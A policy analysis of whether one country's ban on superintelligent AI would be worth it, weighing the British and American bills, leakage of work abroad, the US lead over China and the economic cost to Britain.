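# What a first national ban on superintelligence would cost and what it would stop

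## The dilemma and the kinds of ban it concerns

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, and people disagree about whether anyone soon will. In November 2025, the British government acknowledged "considerable debate and uncertainty" in a written answer to a peer, but said it had to take the possibility seriously (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

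The most likely builders of superintelligence are companies doing frontier development, which means building AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. Training and running these systems takes a great deal of compute, or processing capacity, mostly from specialised chips in data centres. The problems with a national ban begin with the enormous differences in how much frontier development countries host.

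### Why begin with one country

Most campaigners for a ban want a treaty. Andrea Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, argues that only a worldwide prohibition removes the danger, because superintelligence built anywhere threatens every nation. Miotti founded ControlAI, the non-profit that drafted a British bill and advised on an American one. No such treaty exists, but a government can begin with a national law. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents the British proposal as "a first step toward an international agreement".

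ControlAI's plan *A Narrow Path* sets out the whole sequence. In Phase 0, countries immediately pass laws and set up domestic institutions to prevent the development of AI that people cannot control. ControlAI expects these measures, if governments carry them out correctly, to hold off superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1 adds international institutions, so that neither rivalry between states nor a rogue developer undoes the national laws. Phase 2 uses the time to build a science of AI that stays under human control.

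Phase 0 would prevent superintelligence for 20 years only if it applied to everyone able to build superintelligence. A country that adopted Phase 0 alone would achieve less. ControlAI also wants a coordinated response because it sees dangers in one power imposing a solution on the rest.

A country might choose to be the first mover, the first to ban superintelligence development in its own law before a treaty obliges it to, in order to protect itself. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced the British bill, told the Commons that superintelligence in Britain would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. But a national ban would do little to protect the country if Miotti is right that a system built abroad would be just as dangerous.

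The better reason for a first national ban is its potential influence on other governments. In January 2026 a peer asked the government to prevent superintelligence on British soil and to champion an international prohibition (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026). Three weeks later a speaker in the Lords said that Mary Warnock's committee on in vitro fertilisation had helped set a global standard, before the science had caught up, with its 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 29th January 2026*, 2026). Sobel wants AI safety on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

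### Three things a ban can prohibit

Legislators in the UK and the US proposed very different versions of such a law in September 2026. Sobel brought the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill before the Commons on 8 September, under a procedure that gives a backbencher ten minutes to argue for a new bill. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists the motion. The Standard (2026) reports that Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Senate on 23 September, and that the Democrat Greg Casar introduced it in the House a day later. Neither bill has become law.

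**A ban by outcome** forbids superintelligence and defines it by what it could do. Section 3 of ControlAI's British bill, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines an ASI system as one that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom through its capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities, which are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. A system could outdo every living mathematician and still fall outside this definition if it lacked those capabilities.

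Under the American bill, an AI counts as superintelligence if it exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains, or if it could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. This wording is from the sponsors' press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The first of these tests was much wider when the sponsors announced the bill on 3 September. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* then covered any system able to "match or exceed" people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor might argue that existing chatbots already match people at a broad range of tasks. Exceeding people across most domains is closer to what "superintelligence" usually means.

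The weakness of any definition by outcome is timing, because the clearest proof that a system can overpower the state is that it has done so, and by then prosecution is of little use. ControlAI's draft therefore covers earlier stages of development. Section 7 makes it an offence to engage in activities designed to develop an ASI system or to facilitate its development, or to act with reckless disregard for the risk of doing either. Section 8 presumes a substantial risk wherever someone's work has materially improved certain dangerous skills in an AI. It is no defence that the work was meant to do good, or that the developer followed a voluntary safety code.

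**A ban on precursors** covers the resources, capabilities and research aims that bring superintelligence closer. ControlAI's draft treats these very unequally:

- Compute is a "precursor resource", and the main duty there is record-keeping. The Home Secretary may designate suppliers, who must log who receives how much and, so far as they know, for what purpose. Any supplier, designated or not, must report a suspected offence.
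- "Precursor skills" are capabilities of an AI system: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. They count only where the system can exercise them without meaningful human control. Developers must take precautions against improving them, such as filtering the training data.
- "Precursor accelerants" are research aims. The draft names one, automated AI research and development, and makes pursuing it a crime.

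Automated research here means aiming to have AI systems carry out a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". A system has that autonomy if it shapes the objectives, designs or methods of the research without a person specifying or approving them before each material stage. A laboratory whose engineers approve every stage in advance would seem to fall outside this definition, however much of the work AI systems do. The size of this gap would depend on what a court accepted as approval.

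Under section 7 of ControlAI's draft, activities designed to materially improve a precursor skill count as facilitating the development of superintelligence. So a company that deliberately trained a model to hack unaided would commit the principal offence, even if the model were far from able to defeat an army. Read this way, the draft is in practice mostly a ban on precursors. The American bill has a similar element. Casar says in the press release that it would immediately halt AI's capacity to develop biochemical weapons and to develop new AI in place of humans.

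When ControlAI published its plan, *A Narrow Path*, one reader objected that a rule against AI improving AI addressed few additional threats and would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter. ControlAI replied that its rule applied only to "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimisation, and not to code that humans write. The rejoinder was that nearly all useful AI today, including ChatGPT, comes from optimisation. That seems right, so the distinction would exempt ordinary software but hardly any of the AI industry. The British draft instead narrows its ban through the exception for human approval.

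**A ban above a compute threshold** covers systems based on the amount of computation used to train them, regardless of what they can do. The American bill generally defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations, which are single calculations on numbers. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the figure every year. A chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 317 years to reach the threshold, and 10,000 chips working at that rate would take under 12 days.

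Until the department was fully staffed and had set its safety rules, the bill would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a covered system (fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model) or deploying an unreleased one. Afterwards a developer would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The ban on superintelligence itself would be permanent.

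A compute threshold gives inspectors something to count, and developers can know in advance whether a project will exceed it. Where to set it is still a matter of judgement. A 2025 Senate bill, summarised by Congress Docket, used the same term, "advanced artificial intelligence system", for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold ten times higher. A deeper problem, raised by another reader of *A Narrow Path*, is that regulating and monitoring large data centres does not easily block progress in algorithms. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute, so systems below a fixed threshold can become more capable each year. The yearly adjustment addresses this only if the department keeps lowering the threshold.

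The British draft has no such threshold, and a large training run is not in itself a crime under it. A ban defined purely by outcome forbids something that nobody can yet do. The other two kinds of ban cost the country more because they stop work that companies are doing now.

### Penalties, reach and the text before Parliament

| Conduct | ControlAI's UK draft | US bill, from Orlando Advocate and The Standard |
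|---|---|---|
| Developing or deploying superintelligence | Up to life in prison; for companies, a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | Up to 20 years in prison; for companies, the "corporate death penalty" |
| Pursuing automated AI research | The same penalties as for superintelligence | An immediate halt, according to Casar |
| Neglecting precautions against dangerous skills | A fine, at a level left to later regulations | The new department supervises the removal of dangerous capabilities |
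| Training a system with 10²⁵ operations or more | No offence in itself | Unlawful during the pause, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison or the "corporate death penalty" |

The "corporate death penalty" is forced dissolution, in which a company loses its charter and permanently stops doing business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Some people who broke the American rules would face a ten-year ban from the AI industry instead of prison. The British draft adds a daily fine on companies that keep offending. After a conviction for developing or deploying superintelligence, the court must also order that the models, code and hardware involved be forfeited and normally destroyed. The British prohibitions bind the Crown, so the government could not build a superintelligence either.

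The draft's geographic scope matters more to the dilemma than the length of its prison sentences. Under section 38, a person commits an offence only through activities in the United Kingdom, but an activity qualifies if a substantial part of its technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place there. A laboratory that rented chips abroad and kept its researchers in London would probably still break the law, while one that moved the entire project to another country would not. The draft therefore allows some leakage, which is the share of the banned activity that moves abroad or is replaced by others there.

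Both bills try to make up for this with diplomacy. The British draft requires the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide prohibition and to convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting on the subject in each half of the year. The American bill would make it US policy to pursue international agreements and coordination with allies, and names export controls as one of the tools. The United States would therefore be negotiating while controlling exports that other countries want, whereas the British draft mainly requires the Home Secretary to ask other countries to agree.

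Published sources only partly confirm that ControlAI's draft matches the bill that Sobel introduced. ControlAI published the proposal on 7 September, the day before the motion, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), and Parliament's listing for the day gives a title but no text. Pinsent Masons and Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) both quote the introduced bill's definition of ASI, which differs from the draft's only in having "capability" instead of "capabilities". Pinsent Masons also confirms the curbs on precursors, the duty to seek a treaty and the new offences, with large fines or imprisonment, but gives no figures. The life sentence, the turnover fines, the crime of automated research and the territorial limit are therefore known only from the draft, which has slips that a final text would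 presumably correct. For instance, section 20 sets the penalty for an offence under section 13(7), but the offence is in section 13(9).

### The argument in premises

Suppose that a country hosts a share *s* of the world's frontier development and bans all of it, and that leakage is *ℓ*. The direct impact of the ban is the frontier development that it stops or delays, after subtracting what moves elsewhere:

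direct impact = *s* × (1 − *ℓ*)

As a hypothetical example, if leakage is one half, a ban in a country with 2% of the world's work stops 1% of the world total, and a ban in a country with 60% stops 30%. Induced impact is a separate quantity that measures how the ban changes other countries' conduct. It is positive if other governments follow, and it could be negative if they loosen their own rules to attract the business.

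The cost is what the country gives up by banning superintelligence: investment, jobs, military advantages and perhaps its lead. A lead is the time by which the most advanced country is ahead of the next. In these terms, the dilemma is a short argument.

1. The impact of a national ban grows with the country's share of frontier development.
2. The cost of the ban to that country grows with the same share.
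3. Countries ban alone only when the cost is low.

Therefore the countries likely to ban first are countries whose bans stop little.

A first mover faces a low cost, which implies that it hosts a small share, and therefore that its ban has a small impact. This reasoning is valid if cost and impact rise strictly with the share. If they only tend to rise with it, the conclusion is also only a tendency, and a supporter of national bans should look for exceptions. The exceptions are the middle cases, countries whose ban might have a large impact for its cost because they host something hard to move, supply something others need, or have influence over other governments.

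The argument must also use "impact" in the same sense throughout. For direct impact, premise 1 follows almost arithmetically, provided that leakage does not rise steeply with the share. But the British campaigners are counting on induced impact, and a country's influence cannot be calculated from the number of its data centres. Someone could accept all three premises for direct impact and still expect a British ban to achieve a great deal.

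The argument also does not show that a cheap ban is poor value. If cost and impact rise in proportion, a small country's ban has as much impact per pound as a large country's, but less impact in total. The argument does give a reason not to expect the first ban to have a large impact by itself.

Several people make parts of this argument without combining them. Miotti told a reporter that a national law does not solve the problem of superintelligence developed somewhere else (reported in Turkish in Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! "Çernobil boyutunda felaket" uyarısı geldi*). The Mondaq note on Britain's course also says that individual jurisdictions cannot deal with the issue in isolation. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* argues that an emergency off-switch for AI models can work only with international agreement on when and how to use it.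 These remarks all concern impact. Critics on the other side of the debate raise the worry about cost. The Standard reports their warning that slowing American development could weaken the country's competitiveness. Premise 3 mostly goes unstated.

Each premise could turn out false. Premise 1 would fail if a country with hardly any frontier laboratories controlled an input that every developer needs and nobody can quickly replace. It would also fail if the work left a large host country so easily that even a ban there stopped little. Data on where the chips and researchers are, and on how fast banned industries have relocated, would help test this premise. Evidence on induced impact has to come from past bans in small countries, both those that spread and those that did not. The Warnock limit did spread, but one example cannot show how often that happens.

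Premise 2 is doubtful if a leading country would lose little by stopping. If superintelligence would overpower its makers, as Miotti believes, a country that renounces it loses only the useful AI it would have developed along the way. A long enough lead might also let a country pause without falling behind. The premise could fail in another way if small host countries lost a lot of investment by passing bans that stop almost nothing.

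Premise 3 is a claim about how governments behave, so one clear case of a country banning its own major industry when rivals were ready to take the business would damage it. A government might do this because of fear, public anger or a misjudgement of the cost. Even if the premise is true, a country could still enact a conditional ban, which would take effect only once specified other countries had joined, because it would not bear most of the cost until then.

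## What one country's ban would stop

The first premise of the dilemma is that a national ban has more impact the larger the country's share of frontier development. Whether this is true depends partly on which of two reasonable measures of direct impact one uses, and for some countries they give very different results.

### Capacity removed and delay

Capacity removed is the measure already introduced, *s* × (1 − *ℓ*), or the country's share of frontier development less leakage.

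Delay is how much later a given level of capability first appears anywhere in the world because of a ban. It is closer to what the campaigners want. If a superintelligence built abroad is as dangerous as one built at home, what matters is when the first one is built, which depends on the leading country. A ban in a country that is behind barely changes that date. If the leader bans it, the delay is at most about as long as its lead, because the next country can still build one.

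Suppose three countries host all frontier AI development, and country A is six months ahead of country B. The leakage rates here are hypothetical.

| Country | Share | Leakage | Capacity removed by its ban | Delay from its ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 30% | 52.5% | Up to about six months |
| B | 20% | 20% | 16% | About zero |
| C | 5% | 80% | 1% | About zero |

C has a high leakage rate because a small host may have only a few laboratories, with most of their investors and customers abroad, and these laboratories could easily leave. The capacity a ban removes therefore rises faster than the country's share of the work. A hosts 15 times as much work as C, and its ban removes more than 50 times as much capacity. Delay does not follow the same pattern, since B's ban causes none even though B hosts a fifth of the world's work.

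The delay from a national ban depends on how far the country's best developer is ahead of the best developer anywhere else. Competition among the country's own companies doesn't affect the delay, because the ban stops them all at once. If a country hosted the world's best laboratory and no others, its ban would delay superintelligence only by that laboratory's lead over its nearest foreign competitor, which might be a few weeks.

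Relocation is one reason A's ban could delay the frontier by more or less than six months. If one of A's laboratories moved its staff and models abroad and resumed work after three months, the delay would be about three months, however far behind B was.

The other complication is that B may have been learning from A. A follower can read the leader's papers, hire its staff and skip the approaches that failed. It can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. After A's ban, B could still imitate whatever A had already released, so it might reach the point where A stopped on schedule. Beyond that point it would have nobody to copy. If *L* is the lead in months, *T* is the number of further months that A would have needed to reach some target, and *r* is B's later pace as a fraction of A's, then

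delay = *L* + *T* × (1/*r* − 1)

For a target 24 months ahead of A and a lead of six months, the delay varies a lot with B's pace:

| B's pace after catching up | Delay |
|---|---|
| Three-quarters of A's | 14 months |
| Nine-tenths of A's | 8.7 months |
| The same as A's | 6 months |
| A tenth faster, for instance because A's researchers have joined B | 3.8 months |

If the follower can keep up the leader's pace alone, a ban by the leader delays superintelligence by at most about the length of its lead. The more the follower depends on the leader, the longer the delay, and this effect is larger the further away superintelligence is.

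### Who hosts the frontier

A and B roughly resemble the United States and China. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, uses customs records to estimate where AI chips end up. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries have the remaining 18%. In an older Epoch AI count of large AI chip clusters, from May 2025, the US had about three-quarters of the total and China had 15%, while Germany, Japan and France had only marginal shares.

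The Chinese figure is the least certain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but this leaves out chips smuggled past American export controls. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had by then brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, though the true number could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of China's AI compute. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch's data on computing clusters, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

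A share of compute is also not quite a share of frontier development, because most AI chips do other work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, in H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
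| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, puts world capacity at 17.1 million, so these five developers were using a little over a third of it. Even their share includes a lot of inference, or running finished models for users. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research in 2025. A ban on frontier development would not necessarily restrict inference.

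All five are American companies or, in the case of the London-based Google DeepMind, belong to one. Their home country therefore has an even stronger position at the frontier than its 72% of compute suggests. Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into an index of model capability, and every model that has led this index since 2023 came from the US, at least up to December 2025, when the data end. (The database credits Google DeepMind's models to both the US and the UK.)

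China's share looks much larger in a count of models. Stanford counted 50 notable AI models from American companies in 2025 and 30 from Chinese ones, up from 15 a year earlier (The Next Web, 2026). But a notable model can be far from the frontier, and a count gives a small model the same weight as a huge one. Poleg instead adds up the estimated training compute of the models in Epoch's database and finds that the US and China account for nearly all of it.

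Compute shares seem the best available guide to how much capacity a ban would remove, so 72% and 10% are reasonable values of *s*. With those values, every other country is in roughly C's position. How long a ban would delay superintelligence depends on where the top developers are. All or nearly all of the leaders are in one country, and the runners-up are in China.

### How far ahead the United States is

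An American ban would delay the frontier by roughly the American lead over China, which most estimates from 2026 put between six and nine months.

The most carefully documented of these comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing centre for AI. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested up to then, using a method from the design of school exams. Each model is a student and each task is a question. From the pattern of right and wrong answers, a statistical model estimates both how able the students are and how hard the questions are. The probability that a model with capability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* is

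*p* = σ(*θ* − *δ*)

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. A model that is exactly as capable as the task is difficult succeeds half the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on the resulting scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means that GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released some eight months earlier.

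DeepSeek's own test results suggested a lag of only about two months. CAISI's estimate seems more trustworthy because CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and included some that are not public, so developers could not easily have prepared for them. But CAISI is part of the government of one of the two competitors.

Epoch AI reaches a similar figure using a different method. On its index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Dan Wang puts the lag at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026). Ahmed (2026) suggests in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months as the US tightens export controls and cracks down on distillation.

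America's average AI lead over several years is a better guide to what a ban would achieve than a ranking taken just after a follower's release, when the gap is smallest. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ranked third in the world that month on a widely used index of model intelligence. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. By mid-September Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth as American companies released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

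Other reports measure the gap in test scores. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) found that the best American model was ahead by 2.7% in March 2026. In October, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which DeepSeek's newest model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, against 83.4 for Anthropic's model. Bloomberg had put the gap at 15% earlier in the year. These percentages can't be converted into months, because scores bunch together as the best models approach full marks, even if the leader could do much harder tasks that the test leaves out. But a fall from 15% to 3% in one year is some evidence that the lead is shrinking, and Epoch's minimum of four months shows that it has been short before.

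All these estimates cover only models the evaluators could access. If American companies hold back their strongest systems for longer than Chinese companies do, their actual lead is longer than the published estimates.

The delay from an American ban depends on how soon another country's developers, whether their models are open or closed, would reach the American frontier. This American lead is easily confused with the gap between closed models and open-weight ones, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. That figure indicates how soon capabilities become available for anyone to download. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the British government's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months on cybersecurity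 tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The American lead and the open-closed gap move together because the strongest open models are mostly Chinese, but they still differ, since OpenAI has released open models and Alibaba has kept some of its best ones closed.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who support a worldwide halt, reach a similar estimate for a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the US paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China stopped as well, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years. On these estimates, a Chinese ban alone would cause no delay, but it would add well over a year to the delay from an American ban.

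How much Chinese developers have been learning from American ones is harder to establish. The Korea Times reports that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of using distillation to extract capabilities from advanced US models. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, argues more broadly that American companies give away their advantage by publishing key techniques, releasing software openly, securing their systems poorly and training employees who leave for Chinese companies. If this is how China keeps up, an American ban would slow Chinese progress too, and the resulting delay would be longer than the American lead.

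Mint reports that Robert Lea, the analyst behind the Bloomberg figures, instead credits China's progress to growing expertise and to researchers' skill at getting the most out of their hardware. If Lea is right, we should expect Chinese developers to continue at nearly their old pace without an American leader.

The size of the lag cannot settle this question. The US has about seven times as much AI compute as China, according to Freedom Frequency, yet China has stayed within about a year of the frontier for most of the time since 2023. Either efficient research or copying would produce that pattern. Nobody seems to have measured *r*, so the estimate of six to nine months could be much too low.

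### How the work could leave

So far this report has assumed that leakage would happen. Leahy and Alfour describe several ways it could, although they are arguing against a ban on new American data centres and think every country should ban superintelligence itself. They give examples but don't estimate the size of each effect.

Staff can leave most easily. Leahy and Alfour mention Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who started a superintelligence company in Israel, and Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found an AI company in France. They add that several researchers from leading American laboratories have returned to China. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the US has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. A ban would presumably reduce that number further. But Wang says that Chinese researchers go to America partly for the compute, and a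 researcher who moved to a country with few chips would probably get less done.

**Foreign subsidiaries** let a company move a whole project abroad without moving its headquarters. Leahy and Alfour name the United Arab Emirates and China as possible destinations for American companies. ControlAI's British draft would not prevent such a move if the company moved everything. Google DeepMind's parent company in California, for instance, already has a very large stock of chips.

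**Rented foreign compute** lets researchers keep working without leaving the banning country. The policy analyst Lennart Heim points out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that people can use AI chips remotely. Chinese companies can use data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere this way, which weakens the American export controls. Much the same could happen under a ban, since OpenAI and Anthropic already rent nearly all their chips, according to Epoch AI. Researchers who used foreign chips from a banning country would still break a law like the British draft, but they would be harder to catch than a company with a large data centre at home.

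If an American ban stopped American companies but did not control what foreign customers did with American data centres, foreign developers could rent the chips that American laboratories had just given up. The ban might then hand the world's largest stock of AI compute to developers who had been behind. To prevent this, the law would have to cover all training on American soil, whoever the customer was.

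**Capital** moves quickly, and most of it is currently in the US. The Next Web puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the US and $12.4 billion in China. Even a small fraction of the American money would be a large increase for any other country if it moved there. Customers could redirect their spending too. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI, so gaining even part of that business would give them far more to spend on research. Governments might block some of these flows, and investors might hesitate to put money into Chinese companies even if it were legal.

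**Rivals filling the gap** is a form of leakage in which nobody moves. If country B bans frontier development and stops buying chips, the manufacturers can sell those chips to country A. When chips are scarce, B's ban may mostly change who gets them. Developers could also turn a lot of existing capacity to new uses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* observes that the top laboratories use only part of the world's AI compute. A cloud company abroad could switch some of its chips to frontier training if it were paid enough.

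Leahy and Alfour also worry that companies in the banning country that cannot build data centres would spend the money on better algorithms instead. They cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, that training the early language model GPT-2 may have cost about $43,000 originally, while training an equivalent model now costs about $73. Better algorithms are a serious problem for a ban on data centres or a fixed compute threshold, but less of a problem for a law that also prohibits the research behind them, as long as officials can detect it.

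If the US banned superintelligence, the supply of chips abroad would roughly limit how much of the work could move quickly. If 28% of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents are outside the US, that leaves about 4.8 million. The five big developers use 6.1 million, and if they all divide it as OpenAI does, about half goes to research and training. To continue this work abroad at the same scale, they would need nearly two-thirds of all the AI chips outside the US, or practically all of them if they couldn't use China's. This calculation combines separate estimates and ignores any chips that companies managed to ship out, but it suggests that most of the work could not resume elsewhere the next month.

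The ceiling would rise over time. World AI capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. If capacity outside the US grew at that rate, it would match the whole world's pre-ban total in about 13 months. Growth would probably be slower than that, because American companies have driven much of the growth so far. Five of them held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch's estimate. Still, leakage from a large country could start low and climb for years, which a single value of *ℓ* doesn't show.

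### Evidence from carbon and stem cells

No country has banned frontier AI, so nobody has measured leakage directly. The closest numerical comparison is carbon leakage, which is the increase in emissions that a climate policy causes abroad, divided by the reduction at home. This is almost the same definition as that of *ℓ*, and carbon leakage works through similar channels. Factories can move or lose business to foreign competitors, and a country that burns less fuel makes fuel cheaper for everyone else, much as a country that stops buying chips leaves more for its rivals.

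Branger and Quirion's 2014 paper, *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, pooled 25 economic studies. Typical estimates of leakage ran from 5% to 25%, with a mean of 14%, where the policy did not tax the carbon in imports. Nearly all of these estimates came from simulations. Naegele and Zaklan's 2019 paper, *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?*, examined actual trade flows and found no evidence that Europe's carbon market had caused leakage. The extreme result, from Babiker in 2005, was leakage of 130%, which means the policy increased world emissions. In that model, energy-intensive companies could relocate freely and foreign goods were perfect substitutes for domestic ones.

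If leakage from an American AI ban were 14%, the ban would remove about 62% of the world's capacity. At 25% it would still remove 54%. But leakage would probably be higher for AI, because a ban gives companies a much stronger reason to leave than a carbon price does. A carbon price usually adds a modest amount to a company's costs, whereas a ban makes the whole activity illegal. Steel and cement are also heavy, and their plants are expensive to replace. Chips and power stations are the closest equivalent in AI, but an AI company can serve customers from another continent within a second, and a trained model fits on a few disks. The carbon figures therefore look more like a lower bound than a forecast. Babiker's model may be a better match for the long run, once other countries have had time to build data centres.

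Stem-cell research is a closer match for the movement of scientists. In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to existing cell lines. Furman, Murray and Stern studied the policy's effects in *Growing Stem Cells* (2012). They used citations to trace the research that built on earlier discoveries, and compared American with foreign output before and after the policy. They also compared stem-cell work with research that the policy did not affect. This double comparison, known as difference-in-differences, is meant to separate the policy's effect from trends in American science and worldwide trends in the field.

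American output fell 35 to 40% below the level expected without the policy. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and it shrank afterwards. Scientists at elite American institutions and Americans who worked with foreign partners led the recovery.

So a leading country can slow its own research substantially with a fairly mild rule, but the researchers with the best connections and the most funding from other sources can find ways around it within a few years. Frontier AI companies have plenty of both. The recovery through foreign partners also suggests that leakage may happen through collaboration, with researchers staying at home while their partners do the restricted part of the work abroad.

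But the comparison has large gaps. The 2001 policy let scientists continue with private or state money, whereas a criminal ban would have closed those routes inside the US. The 35 to 40% figure measures how far American output fell below expectations, not how much extra work other countries did. A new stem-cell laboratory is also easier to set up, because it needs nothing comparable to a million AI chips. The study gives no value for *ℓ*, and it counts papers, which are weak evidence of when anyone reached a particular scientific goal.

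However, Premise 1 does not depend on a precise figure for leakage. It would fail for capacity if a large host's ban removed less than a smaller host's. With 72% of the world's AI compute in the US and 10% in China, an American ban would remove less than a Chinese ban with no leakage only if American leakage exceeded 86%. Most of the carbon leakage estimates are far lower, and the shortage of foreign chips makes leakage that high implausible in the first year, though it would be more plausible after several years of construction abroad. The premise holds even more strongly for delay, because a ban anywhere except the US would directly cause almost none, and an American ban would probably cause less than a year unless Chinese developers depend heavily on American work.

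## What a ban costs the country that passes it

The second premise of the dilemma is that the cost of a ban also grows with a country's share of frontier development. That cost is less than the value of the work that stops, because the country can move its engineers and chips from training frontier models to other work, such as running existing models for customers. The country loses the difference in value between the two uses.

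LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) makes a hopeful version of this point, arguing that prohibiting superintelligence would redirect the technology sector towards more valuable kinds of AI. Redirection seems easier in a small host country than in a large one. A few British laboratories could rent out their chips at the world price. If the five big American developers gave up all their research and training, they would free about 3 million H100-equivalents on the previous section's estimates, or around a sixth of the world's total, and the rent on each chip would probably fall.

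Most estimates of AI's economic value measure the gains from using AI. A country that stops developing frontier systems can still use foreign ones, so those estimates would overstate the cost of a ban.

### The £400 billion at stake in Britain

The figure most likely to come up in a British debate about cost is £400 billion. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report published in November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says AI could enlarge the British economy by up to that much after ten years. The committee offers this as a reason to manage AI's risks well, not as the price of a ban, but an opponent of a ban could easily present it as one.

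The committee calculated the figure from an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in British labour productivity (output per hour worked). It applied the top of this range to current GDP and got £38 billion of extra output a year, which implies an economy of about £2.9 trillion. Growth of 1.3% a year for ten years compounds to 13.8%, and 13.8% of £2.9 trillion is about £400 billion. The bottom of the range gives about £120 billion. Both results assume people work as many hours as before. If AI put many people out of work for long periods, output would rise by less than productivity.

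Others have turned similar estimates into very different sums. In *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*, Reeves used the same OECD range and spoke of up to £140 billion of additional output by 2035. The consultancy BCG also has a figure of £400 billion, for broad use of off-the-shelf AI tools. *The UK's £1 Trillion AI Opportunity Methodology* explains that BCG's figure is the total gain over a decade. The committee's £400 billion is the gain in the tenth year alone, and adding up all ten years would give more than £2 trillion.

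All these sums come from use. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, explain how they built the OECD estimate. For each sector of the economy they multiply three numbers:

productivity gain = improvement on each task × share of tasks exposed to AI × share of firms that adopt AI

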